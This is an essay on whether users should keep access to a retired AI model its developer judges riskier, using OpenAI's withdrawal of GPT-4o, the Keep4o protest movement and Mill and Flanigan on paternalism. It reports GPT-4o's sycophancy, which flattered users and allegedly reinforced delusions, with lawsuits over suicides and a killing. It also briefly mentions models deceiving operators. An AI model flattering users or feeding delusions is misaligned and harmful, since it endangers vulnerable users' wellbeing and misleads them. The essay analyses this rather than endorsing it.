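# Should users be allowed to keep using an AI model its developer judges less safe?

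## How a model is retired, and what happened with GPT-4o

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. The companies that build these models release new ones every few months and withdraw old ones. Most people switch to the newer model without much thought, but some object, occasionally to losing a model that its maker considers riskier than the replacement. The clearest case so far is GPT-4o. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested, and removed it again in February 2026.

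Opinion on the case divides roughly three ways. Some people think adults should be allowed to keep using the model if they want it. Others think a developer should withdraw a model it believes is hurting people. A middle group would keep it available on conditions such as age checks, warnings and monitoring.

Deprecation is the announcement that a developer will retire a model, usually with a date and a recommended replacement. Retirement is the point after which the developer no longer serves the model to users. Anthropic, which makes Claude, deprecated three models of its Claude 3 family in May 2025 and shut off access two months later. About 200 people then held a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse, which Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes in its opening. Companies do not always keep the two terms separate. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o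 and other ChatGPT models* uses "deprecated" for the day the models became unavailable.

### Keeping a model means continued supply

ChatGPT users don't have their own copy of the model. Its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, are stored on computers that OpenAI owns or rents, and every message is sent to those computers for processing. People who prefer GPT-4o can therefore keep using it only if OpenAI keeps running it.

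According to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*, each extra model in a consumer product needs customer support, evaluation, and safety monitoring, clutters the menu, and takes computing capacity that newer models could use. Users would be free of the developer only if it released the model with open weights, meaning that it published the trained parameters so that others could run the model themselves. OpenAI has not done this for GPT-4o.

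A developer can also greatly reduce access to a model before ending it. The mildest change is a new default. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT, it moved users whose menu was set to "Latest" to the new model but did not move those who had explicitly picked GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. People on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription, received a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and could not choose between GPT-6 and Sol.

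A legacy model is an older model that users can still select after a newer one has become the default. In workplaces and universities, an administrator has to turn this option on, and it lasts for what OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* calls a limited transition period. A developer may also reserve the option for paying users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o from August 2025 and later with o3 and GPT-4.5.

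Routing is harder to notice. The developer automatically sends a message to a different model from the one the user selected, as OpenAI began doing in autumn 2025 with conversations that showed signs of acute distress. The user still sees GPT-4o in the menu, but some of the replies come from another model.

The developer then removes the model from the app. Users keep their old conversations, but a successor model writes any new replies. Some customers may keep access longer than others. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose, until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after everyone else lost it.

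The last step is removal from the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Developers offer models there as snapshots, which are dated versions that do not change. OpenAI will shut down the remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o's main text model in January 2027, so for most of 2026 a programmer could still use a model that an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber could not.

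### GPT-4o from launch to removal

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model could take in and produce text, images and sound. At the launch, presenters interrupted it mid-sentence and it kept up. When a researcher panted into the microphone, it suggested he slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted one word that day, "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. These details come from 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese history of the model and the movement to save it.

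Part of GPT-4o's appeal came from its training. OpenAI showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried in February 2026. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily users. This training may also help explain the model's best-known fault, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own good. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew one update within days because the flattery had become absurd.

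OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day without warning. Users filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit with complaints. Platformer reported that some had lost a working routine or suspected OpenAI of sending their questions to cheaper models, while others had lost something closer to a companion. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday Altman had said the model would come back, and he wrote that suddenly deprecating models people depended on in their work "was a mistake". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers only, and Altman told them the company would watch usage before deciding how long to keep older models.

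This remains the only clear victory of Keep4o, the user movement against removing GPT-4o. In late September 2025 its supporters noticed the routing and started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop letting another model answer under GPT-4o's name. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied publicly that the routing was a safety measure, and OpenAI continued it.

Altman's statements that autumn were mixed. In mid-October he announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate erotica with ChatGPT. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he framed the change as an effort to "treat adult users like adults". Two weeks later, in a livestreamed question session dominated by GPT-4o's supporters, he said that some users loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised that paying adults would keep access,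 at least for now, and said he hoped OpenAI would eventually build models people liked more.

"For now" lasted three months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave subscribers 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in May 2026 the company gave ChatGPT users 30 days to leave GPT-4.5 and 90 to leave o3. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona who says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt, told the Journal that "getting rid of it is evil". Because some users considered themselves in a romantic relationship with the model, many also remarked that it would leave the day before Valentine's Day. OpenAI removed it on 13 February as planned.

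The campaign has continued since, with smaller demands. On 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards and several hundred paper cranes. A petition from early February had already asked for open weights under a non-commercial research licence. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked for the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that also permits commercial use. It added that if OpenAI was undecided about publishing the model, the company should at least promise not to delete it. On 7 October a supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for all its retired models. He wanted only the finished model, without its training data or methods, and compared this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI had answered none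 of this by 11 October.

On that date the main petition to keep GPT-4o selectable in ChatGPT and the API had 23,930 signatures. The February petition for open weights had 472. The larger petition dates from April 2025, so publicity may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that most supporters want the service they had, and that few would be content with weights they would need expensive hardware to run.

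### The reasons OpenAI gave, and the ones it did not

OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for retiring GPT-4o. First, it said it had built what it learned from the subscribers who asked in August for GPT-4o to return into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Those subscribers had wanted time to move their work over and had liked the model's warmth, and the changes included controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Second, "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let OpenAI concentrate on the models most people use. OpenAI did not say in the announcement that GPT-4o was harmful. It did repeat the principle of "treating adults like adults", in connection with a planned version of ChatGPT for over-18s.

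The Journal gives a different account, citing people briefed on the decision. They said OpenAI officials explained in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they had found its potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain, and that they preferred to push users towards safer alternatives. The developer's risk judgment is its conclusion that one model is more likely than another to cause harm. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the lawsuits forced OpenAI to retire the model.

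The Journal's sources are anonymous, and they described only part of the reason for the retirement. But their account fits what Altman had said on the record in October. It also fits the routing, which OpenAI probably wouldn't have built if it had been content to let GPT-4o handle people in crisis. The account is compatible with OpenAI's announcement too, since a company can retire a model both because few people use it and because it is a source of harm and litigation, and choose to mention only the first reason. The Journal reports that staff worked on how to present the retirement respectfully, and telling attached users that their favourite model was dangerous would have been hard to do kindly. But because the announcement left out the safety concerns, it gave users no judgment about GPT-4o's risks to examine or dispute.

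The announcement gave the 0.1% figure, which Keep4o's supporters dispute. In their February petition, they objected that ChatGPT had for months automatically switched people to GPT-5, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and that free users could not select it. The Journal's description supports these objections. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat.

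The objection is right up to a point, because a share of all users is a poor measure of demand when most of them could not choose the model. If one user in twenty had been able to select it, to take a hypothetical figure, 0.1% of all users would have been 2% of those with a choice. OpenAI gave no figure for subscribers alone. The absolute number was not small either. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people, though the Journal more cautiously wrote of possibly hundreds of thousands. However, having to open a submenu is only a slight obstacle for someone who thinks a model irreplaceable. Even among people who could choose GPT-4o, very probably only a minority preferred it by January 2026, though a larger one than OpenAI's figure suggests.

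### GPT-5.6, a retirement without a safety reason

A more recent case helps to separate protest about losing a model from disagreement about risk. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a review by the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). On 23 November, the company began rolling out GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary ChatGPT conversations and announced that it would remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December. By then, GPT-5.6 Sol will have been publicly available for five and a half months, compared with 21 months for GPT-4o.

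The reason this time was computing power. OpenAI said it usually retires models two generations behind to free capacity so that more people can use the newer ones, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026). Banasiak's *ChatGPT dostaje nowy model. Dwa starsze idą w odstawkę* (2026) also reports this reason and describes the two-generation rule as OpenAI's standard practice from now on. Neither article mentions any claim that GPT-5.6 is less safe than its successor.

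Users still protested. *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (Blake, 2026) reported that they consider GPT-6.2 inferior, under a headline quoting them as saying "this is painful". Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) found people on X angry at losing their favourite model. OpenAI's internal tests, which do not measure whether people enjoy talking to a model, show clear gains for GPT-6.2 over GPT-6, for example from 62.5% to 78.1% on especially complicated instructions.

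People mourn retired models that nobody has called unsafe, so anger at a retirement is poor evidence of whether a model is safe. Some of Keep4o's requests, such as longer notice and a say in the timing, would therefore be worth debating even if GPT-4o were harmless. The harder question of whether users should keep access despite the risk arises only when a developer has judged a model less safe.

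### Less safe in what sense

"Less safe" can mean at least three things, and they call for different arguments. A model may be more likely to harm its user, for example by encouraging a delusion or giving bad advice to someone thinking of suicide. It may be more useful to people who want to harm others, for example by launching a cyberattack or making a pathogen. Or the model itself may be more likely to misbehave, for example by deceiving its operators or acting against their instructions.

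The concern with GPT-4o is mainly harm to its own user. After the August 2025 protest, Altman wrote in a post reproduced in TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* that if someone is "in a mentally fragile state and prone to delusion", OpenAI does not want the AI to reinforce it. He added that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play, but a small percentage cannot. Other people can also be harmed, as in the lawsuit over a killing, but in the cases at issue the harm allegedly came from the conversation's effect on the user's mind.

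The coalition that asked for open weights in July 2026 based its case on OpenAI's safety report of August 2024, in which the company rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action by the model. Those ratings are relevant to misuse and misbehaviour, but they don't address the charge that GPT-4o can be bad for lonely users.

The case for letting users decide is much weaker when the risk is misuse, because the people who would bear the risk are not the ones choosing. This is why OpenAI refuses some higher-risk biological and cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6, or subjects them to extra checks, whatever the user prefers. When the danger falls mainly on the person who wants the model, the dispute is about whether the developer should override that person's choice for their own good.

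### Autonomy and paternalism

Autonomy is a person's authority to run their own life by their own judgment. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, for that person's own good, without their consent. The usual example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. He does not know the danger, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that anyone who saw him could pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river.

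Stopping him on those grounds is soft paternalism, which allows interference only where a choice is not sufficiently informed or voluntary. Hard paternalism allows interference even with informed and voluntary choices, so it would permit holding him back even if he knew about the rotten planks, had thought it over and still wanted to cross. Mill rejected hard paternalism. He argued that when harm is possible but not certain, only the person himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, and others should warn him and let him go. He made exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

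Mill's passage gives some support to both sides of the GPT-4o dispute. The danger is uncertain, and by Altman's account most users are not harmed, which favours a warning over a ban. But a user deep in a delusion that the model has been reinforcing looks very much like one of Mill's exceptions, and often won't recognise it.

The example also differs from the GPT-4o case in an important way. Mill's bystander seizes a man who could have crossed the bridge without help, whereas OpenAI stopped providing something, which is closer to the owner of the bridge closing it. Withdrawing GPT-4o fits the definition of paternalism if OpenAI did it to protect the people who used the model, but not if it was acting in its own interest by saving computing capacity or limiting its legal exposure, even though users lost the same model.

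## The case for letting adults keep the model

People who want GPT-4o back make many arguments, but the philosophical ones mostly come down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competent adults may take risks with their own lives, including foolish ones.
2. Using an older chatbot model is mainly a risk of that kind.
3. The newer model is not an equivalent substitute for everyone, so retiring the old one costs some users something they can't replace.
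4. Therefore adults who understand the risk should be free to keep using the older model.

OpenAI has publicly endorsed something close to the first premise by talking about treating adults like adults. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises and whether the conclusion gives a developer any duty to keep a model running.

### Mill on risks to oneself

The usual argument for letting adults take risks is Mill's harm principle. Mill held in *On Liberty* that society may use legal force or the pressure of public opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant", so others may argue or plead with him but not compel him. Critics of GPT-4o say that attachment to a flattering model can impair an adult's judgment, which would put some users among the people Mill exempted from the principle.

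Mill based this on utility, which he treated as the final test, rather than on an abstract right. He thought that liberty served people's long-term interests. He argued that a voluntary choice is evidence that the chooser finds the thing desirable or at least bearable, and that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly because it goes by its own tastes. The same reasoning applies to a developer. OpenAI's staff may know how often conversations with GPT-4o go badly, but they know much less about what the good ones are worth to the people having them.

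Mill accepted the obvious objection that hardly any conduct affects only one person, but he thought society should punish conduct only when it breaches a specific duty or poses a definite risk to others. If a man's extravagance leaves him unable to support his family, society may punish him for failing his family, and it could do so just as well if he had put the money into a prudent investment. It should not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but it may punish a soldier who is drunk on duty. Mill thought society should tolerate looser and more speculative harm for the sake of freedom.

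By this test, a father who neglects his children while talking to GPT-4o is responsible for the neglect, whichever model he was using. But a user who has come to believe, in a delusion, that a neighbour is his enemy poses a definite risk to somebody else, so his autonomy is no reason to let the conversation continue. One of the lawsuits against OpenAI concerns a killing. The second premise therefore holds for most use of the model but not all, and a defender of access needs some answer for the exceptions.

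In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill approved of requiring warning labels on poisons, since no buyer could want to be unaware that a substance is poisonous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate in every case, because that would make poisons expensive, and sometimes impossible, to obtain for legitimate uses.

### Flanigan on risky medicines

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan develops a similar position on medicines in her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*. Her subject is close to the GPT-4o case because both involve a product that an authority considers too risky and an adult wants anyway.

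Flanigan starts from informed consent, the rule that doctors may not treat competent patients without their agreement. *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate* (Roberts, 2020) sets out her main example. Frida and Karl both have diabetes. Frida's doctor recommends insulin, but she would rather manage with diet and exercise, and she has the right to refuse the drug even if her doctor thinks she is endangering her health. Karl's doctor recommends diet and exercise. Karl knows he won't keep it up and would rather have insulin, but his doctor refuses to prescribe it and no pharmacist will sell it without a prescription. Flanigan argues that the two cases are morally alike, so Karl should also be allowed to choose the treatment his doctor thinks worse.

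Flanigan's *Respect Patients’ Choices to Self-Medicate* (Cato Unbound, 2017) gives three reasons to let patients choose their own drugs. Respecting their choices probably improves health on balance, partly because patients then trust their doctors. Patients also tend to know better than doctors whether a treatment suits their life as a whole, even when doctors know more about its effect on their health. Most importantly, in her view, people have a right to make intimate decisions about their own bodies, including unwise ones. She would keep regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration to test and certify drugs and publish the results, but they could not forbid anyone to buy them.

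Under this approach, a chatbot developer would publish its judgment that a model is riskier and leave the choice to the user. OpenAI did almost the reverse with GPT-4o.

Replying to a critic in Cato Unbound's *Autonomy's Past and Future* (2017), Flanigan pointed out that experts have biases too, including worries about liability. It is fair to suspect the same of a company facing 13 lawsuits. She also considered how risky choices affect families and colleagues. Steve Jobs horrified his wife and friends by putting off cancer surgery for nine months, but she held that it would still have been wrong to force him. Even if addiction to some drugs weakens the capacity to choose, she would keep the drugs legal and offer treatment to people who want to stop, because bans create dangerous black markets.

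Flanigan's argument depends more on evidence than it first appears to. Roberts, who is sympathetic, concedes that the rights argument would become less and less plausible if free access reliably made people worse off. In *Reconciling informed consent with prescription drug requirements*, Eyal attacked an earlier version of Flanigan's argument. He found that the three studies she had cited to show that prescription rules don't improve safety had all been funded, assisted or commissioned by the drug industry. He also denied that a right to refuse treatment implies a right to obtain drugs. Most people feel that forcing a treatment into someone's body is degrading, but few feel that way about having to ask for a prescription. A rule that only withholds something therefore does much less damage to the respect that informed consent protects.

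Eyal's point counts against the drug analogy, since retiring a model forces nothing on anyone. But his reasoning depends on how people experience a restriction, and some GPT-4o users felt humiliated. A member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as Roon, wrote in November 2025 that the model was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it "dies soon". On Eyal's account, the users' humiliation is a stronger reason to criticise how OpenAI treated them than to say that OpenAI had to keep the model.

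### Whether the new model is a substitute

OpenAI answers the third premise with the warmth controls in its newer models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that users of those models can also choose a "friendly" style. Many of GPT-4o's supporters tried them and were not satisfied. One is Mimi, who had built a companion called Nova on GPT-4o. Some people in her community move their companions to a newer model, but she told TechRadar for *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* (2026) that she could not, because GPT-4o was what allowed Nova to "be" himself.

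The API has not been a full substitute either, even for people who know how to use it. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI removed the continually updated version of GPT-4o from the API on 17 February 2026, four days after the model left ChatGPT. The most recent fixed snapshot still available in August dated from November 2024. Someone who switched to the API in the spring therefore got an older GPT-4o than the one they had been using.

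Reports like Mimi's are good evidence that users lost something, but they can't show whether what they lost was good for them. This complicates the third premise. Users valued GPT-4o for its warmth and constant affirmation, and these seem to be the same qualities that made it risky. If so, no successor could be both safer and fully equivalent. The premise would be true, but each safety improvement would also make the new model a worse substitute for the people who miss the old one.

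### Reliance

Someone who rejects Mill's principle can still think that OpenAI owes these users something, because it encouraged them to depend on GPT-4o. Mill discussed this kind of obligation in connection with contracts and marriage. He wrote that someone who encourages another person to plan part of their life around his continuing to act in a certain way takes on obligations to that person which "may possibly be overruled, but cannot be ignored".

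OpenAI's conduct gave people reason to build habits around the model. By Wu's count, GPT-4o was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original. OpenAI also made promises. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), a partisan document that accuses the company of "strategic theft", lists them most fully. By its account, Altman pledged after the August protest to give "plenty of advance notice" of any future retirement. On 29 October he said on a livestream that there were no plans to retire GPT-4o, and he answered "Yes" when asked whether adults would get older models back without routing. A month later a spokesperson said there was no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The movement says thousands of people renewed subscriptions because of such assurances.

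These statements make 15 days' notice hard to defend, especially as OpenAI later gave o3 users 90 days. They don't prove deception, because a company can have no plan in October and make one in January. But nobody at OpenAI promised to keep GPT-4o permanently, and Altman had said in August that the company would watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. Users' reliance on the model therefore supports a claim to proper notice, an explanation and help with moving. It supports indefinite access only weakly, because adequate warning gives people the chance to stop relying on the model. Restoring the model in August also gave people another six months to depend on it, so each postponement strengthens the complaint against the next retirement.

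### Benefit

The other argument that doesn't depend on liberty is that GPT-4o helped people. Brandon Estrella, the Arizona marketer, credits it with talking him out of suicide. Mimi told TechRadar that it saved her life and helped her reconnect with the people around her, look after herself and her home, and start new projects. The movement has collected more than 1,070 testimonials, including one from a doctoral candidate who passed with the highest honours and one from a carer who says five years of irritable bowel symptoms disappeared after two weeks with the model.

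It also surveyed 604 people. Three quarters said GPT-4o had increased their contact with other people, and 1% said their social lives had got worse. Among those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, for instance because of a disability, 47% said their therapist viewed this positively and none reported a negative view. None of these users found that GPT-5.2 met the same needs.

These numbers do not measure the model's effects. Campaigners ran the survey among people drawn to their cause, and anyone GPT-4o had harmed had little reason to take part. Clients reported their therapists' opinions to the researchers. The movement also claims that the improvement in users' lives was comparable to the effect of antidepressants, citing an R² of 8.4% to 12.1%. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that a statistical model accounts for. Drug trials compare patients who took the drug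 with similar patients who did not. The movement reports no such comparison, so its R² does not measure the same thing as a drug trial's result.

Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially isolated or neurodivergent users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot or using it as a kind of journal. She also thought some people would grieve its removal as they would the loss of a close friend.

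So the size of the benefit is unknown, but with so many detailed accounts, it is very unlikely that there is none. A developer that counts only the harm a retirement prevents ignores the benefit that users lose. Not everyone who gave an account wants unrestricted access. Mimi accepts that GPT-4o had flaws and real risks, and she wants companies to respond with stronger safeguards and better age controls.

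### What Keep4o's supporters asked for

Wu, an independent researcher, conducted the largest study of what the movement demanded. She collected 61,846 public posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding replies, reposts and quote posts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages.

Wu then wrote a codebook, refined it on trial samples, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, to apply it to every post. The program first set aside posts too fragmentary to interpret, which left 57,419. It labelled each of these with a main theme if one fitted, up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and any demands the post made. Wu ran a second pass over categories where errors were more likely. The most common themes were OpenAI's response to its users (15.3%) and experiences with the model (14.9%), while 22.8% of posts fitted no theme.

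About 40% of the interpretable posts (22,879) gave an explicit reason. The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could give two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Posts | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of a relationship | 8,403 | 36.73% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 7,002 | 30.60% |
| User rights and fair treatment | 6,691 | 29.25% |
| No equivalent alternative | 6,448 | 28.18% |
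| Public value and social ethics | 5,763 | 25.19% |
| Personal support and shared working history | 2,597 | 11.35% |
| Other | 365 | 1.60% |

Relationships rank first by a small margin. The user-rights category includes appeals to payment, reliance and consent, so supporters as well as philosophers commonly argue from reliance.

Demands appeared in 27,560 posts, or 48%. The program checked each post for a demand for access and then for up to two others.

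| Demand | Posts | Share of posts making a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability from the company | 12,748 | 46.26% |
| Restored or continued access | 11,613 | 42.14% |
| An end to routing and other changes in behaviour | 5,746 | 20.85% |
| User control over model choice | 5,463 | 19.82% |
| An end to stigma against users | 3,563 | 12.93% |
| Rights and welfare of users or AI | 3,371 | 12.23% |
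| Fair transition and replacement | 3,203 | 11.62% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 976 | 3.54% |
| Other | 377 | 1.37% |
| Refunds, compensation or similar redress | 311 | 1.13% |

Supporters demanded accountability more often than access. Wu defines accountability as a demand that the company explain and disclose major changes, respond to users' concerns, or acknowledge the effects of its decisions. Of the posts with demands, 15,947 did not ask for access, and only 5,132 asked for access alone. User control, the demand closest to Mill's and Flanigan's arguments, appeared in only a fifth of the posts with a demand. Requests for open weights fall under long-term preservation, one of the less common demands.

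Accountability leads access by only four percentage points, though, and Wu has not finished checking the coding. She has tested the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, but not yet the coding of demands or themes. Five language models agreed fairly well on the six main categories of reasons, with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Adding one human coder lowered the range slightly, to 0.61–0.72. Agreement was weaker on the exact combination of reasons in a post.

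One coding rule also understates support for access. The program ignored hashtags, so a post that complained about OpenAI's silence and ended with #keep4o counted only as a demand for accountability, although the person who wrote it presumably wanted to keep the model. The figures count posts rather than people, and the average account wrote nearly ten. People who use a campaign's hashtag also do not represent all GPT-4o users.

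Even with these reservations, the study shows that many supporters wanted something OpenAI could provide without keeping GPT-4o. The company could explain its decision, publish its risk judgment, and admit what people lost when it retired the model.

### Freedom to use and a duty to supply

Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that OpenAI has to run the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person has a claim that another do something only if the other has a duty to that person to do it. Being free to do something doesn't by itself give anyone else such a duty. Atlantic OER's *Rights and Privileges* gives the example of a driving licence, which allows people to drive but doesn't oblige anyone to provide them with a car. The University of Maryland's *Judith Jarvis Thomson* outlines a 1971 essay in which the philosopher argued that a right to life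 does not include a right to be given the bare minimum one needs to go on living. So even if GPT-4o did save Mimi's life, that alone would not oblige OpenAI to keep supplying it.

Mill and Flanigan support users less than one might hope. Mill thought that a ban on selling something wrongs the buyer, but he had in mind laws that stop a willing seller. He also said that people may keep their distance from someone whose conduct they think foolish, and may refuse him optional favours. Flanigan defends a right against government interference, and she says it includes no right to cheap access. Both could object if a government forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o against its will, but neither gives users a claim against OpenAI if it no longer wants to offer the model. Patients seeking unapproved drugs have met a similar obstacle.

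Supporters of access have four replies, and the best is that users relied on the company's assurances. Reliance explains why this particular company would owe something to these particular people, just as someone who has promised a friend a lift on Monday owes them one when a stranger would not. But on this argument the company owes only what it promised, and OpenAI's assurances covered only notice and the near future.

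As paying customers, the users have a better claim than people asking for a favour, but a monthly subscription buys only a month of service. Someone who paid for a year because of OpenAI's assurances has a good case for a refund, though hardly anyone in Wu's sample requested one. Payment can also count against access. Mill could not decide whether people should be free to make a living by encouraging others in a harmful habit, as the keeper of a gambling house does, but he thought liquor dealers' interest in heavy drinking justified restrictions on their trade. A company that collects $20 a month from people who feel unable to leave a chatbot has a similar interest.

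The lack of alternatives matters more. Mill was willing to leave sellers free because buyers could go elsewhere, but only OpenAI has GPT-4o's weights. When the only supplier stops, users are affected much as they would be by a ban. A refusal is therefore more serious, and OpenAI needs a stronger justification for it. Being the only supplier doesn't by itself create a duty to continue, since a restaurant may drop a dish that nobody else can cook. The lack of alternatives is a better argument for letting someone else supply the model than for making OpenAI do so.

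Finally, supporters can say that keeping the model available would cost OpenAI very little, and that refusing looks callous if a small effort would prevent a serious loss. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users is about 100,000 people. At $20 a month, they would pay roughly $24 million a year, though many would have subscribed anyway. OpenAI also planned to keep running versions of GPT-4o for API customers until January 2027, so until then it would not have had to maintain the model for ChatGPT subscribers alone.

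This reply is a fairly strong argument for keeping the model for some months. It weakens once the API versions are gone and the testing, support and monitoring that a separate model needs serve only a small group of users. The reply also covers mainly the expense of computing. If OpenAI believes that GPT-4o is injuring some of its users, those injuries are also a reason not to keep it.

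## The case for withdrawing the model

People defend OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o with different arguments. Some think the company had a duty to stop supplying a product it knew was hurting people. Others claim only that a company may stop offering a product when it likes. Some think GPT-4o's users are better off without it, and others worry about the people around those users. Only some of these arguments would justify taking the model away from everyone.

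### Taking part in the harm

OpenAI produces every reply that a subscriber gets from GPT-4o, and is paid for it. If some of those replies feed a user's delusions, OpenAI is supplying what harms the user, not just failing to step in. If it keeps doing so after learning of the harm, it takes part in that harm.

The case for withdrawing GPT-4o depends heavily on what OpenAI knew. Altman said in October 2025 that the model had been causing some users harm they did not want. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the people suing OpenAI, went further and told the Journal that the company "had knowledge that their chatbot was killing people", as To Vima reported. OpenAI is fighting the lawsuits, so Edelson's claim remains an allegation, but the argument does not need it.

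A developer that keeps a less safe model running can't say in advance which users it may harm. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That kind of defence is reasonable when the complaint is about one person's conversations, but much weaker when it is about the decision to keep a model running. A manufacturer who knows that one heater in ten thousand will catch fire shouldn't sell the heaters without telling anyone, even though he can't say whose house will burn.

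Telling users about a model's risks matters because their consent changes what the developer is responsible for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* contrasts a ban on polluting the air with a ban on making cigarettes. Both bans stop a manufacturer from harming other people, but the cigarette ban is still basically paternalistic because smokers who know the risk have accepted it, while a factory's neighbours never agreed to breathe its smoke. By the same reasoning, OpenAI does little wrong to well-informed users who accept the risks of GPT-4o, and is responsible mainly for harm to users who don't know the risks or can't understand them. If a company doesn't disclose its judgment of the risks, most of its customers are probably in that second group.

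A company is also responsible for how it withdraws a model. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England who has her own GPT-4o persona, told the Journal that the emotional toll of removing the model could lead to suicides. Her warning isn't evidence that any occurred, but a company that withdraws a model for fear of causing suicides can't ignore it. The argument from responsibility therefore supports a gradual withdrawal, with help for people who struggle, better than it supports the 15 days' notice OpenAI gave.

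This argument also makes withdrawal a last resort, because OpenAI's duty is to stop injuring people. If routing or better safeguards could bring GPT-4o's risk down to that of its successors, the company could meet that duty and keep the model. But the Journal's sources said OpenAI had found the potential for harm difficult to contain. If they are right, the case for withdrawal is strong. The same argument counts against releasing the model's weights, because OpenAI would have no way to step in later.

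### Declining to supply

OpenAI can justify withdrawing GPT-4o by showing that it is free to do so, even if it has no duty to. Users have no general claim to the model beyond what the company promised, so the usual complaint is that OpenAI used its freedom paternalistically.

That complaint is harder to make when whoever withholds something also owns it. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia's hard cases is a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, for his sake and without asking him. Because the pills are hers, it is unclear whether hiding them limits his liberty or autonomy at all. OpenAI owns GPT-4o in much the same way, so it may also be unclear whether withdrawing the model limits its users' liberty or autonomy.

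The philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2000) judges such cases by their motive. On her view, an act is paternalistic if one person substitutes her own judgment for another's, on a matter that is properly the other's to decide, because she thinks her judgment is better. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016), which defends a similar view, quotes Shiffrin calling this an "intrusion into and insult to" a person's agency. Paternalism doesn't require force, and Cholbi points out that it can even be an omission, such as withholding information from someone for their own benefit. So OpenAI can't clear itself of paternalism just by saying that it only stopped doing something.

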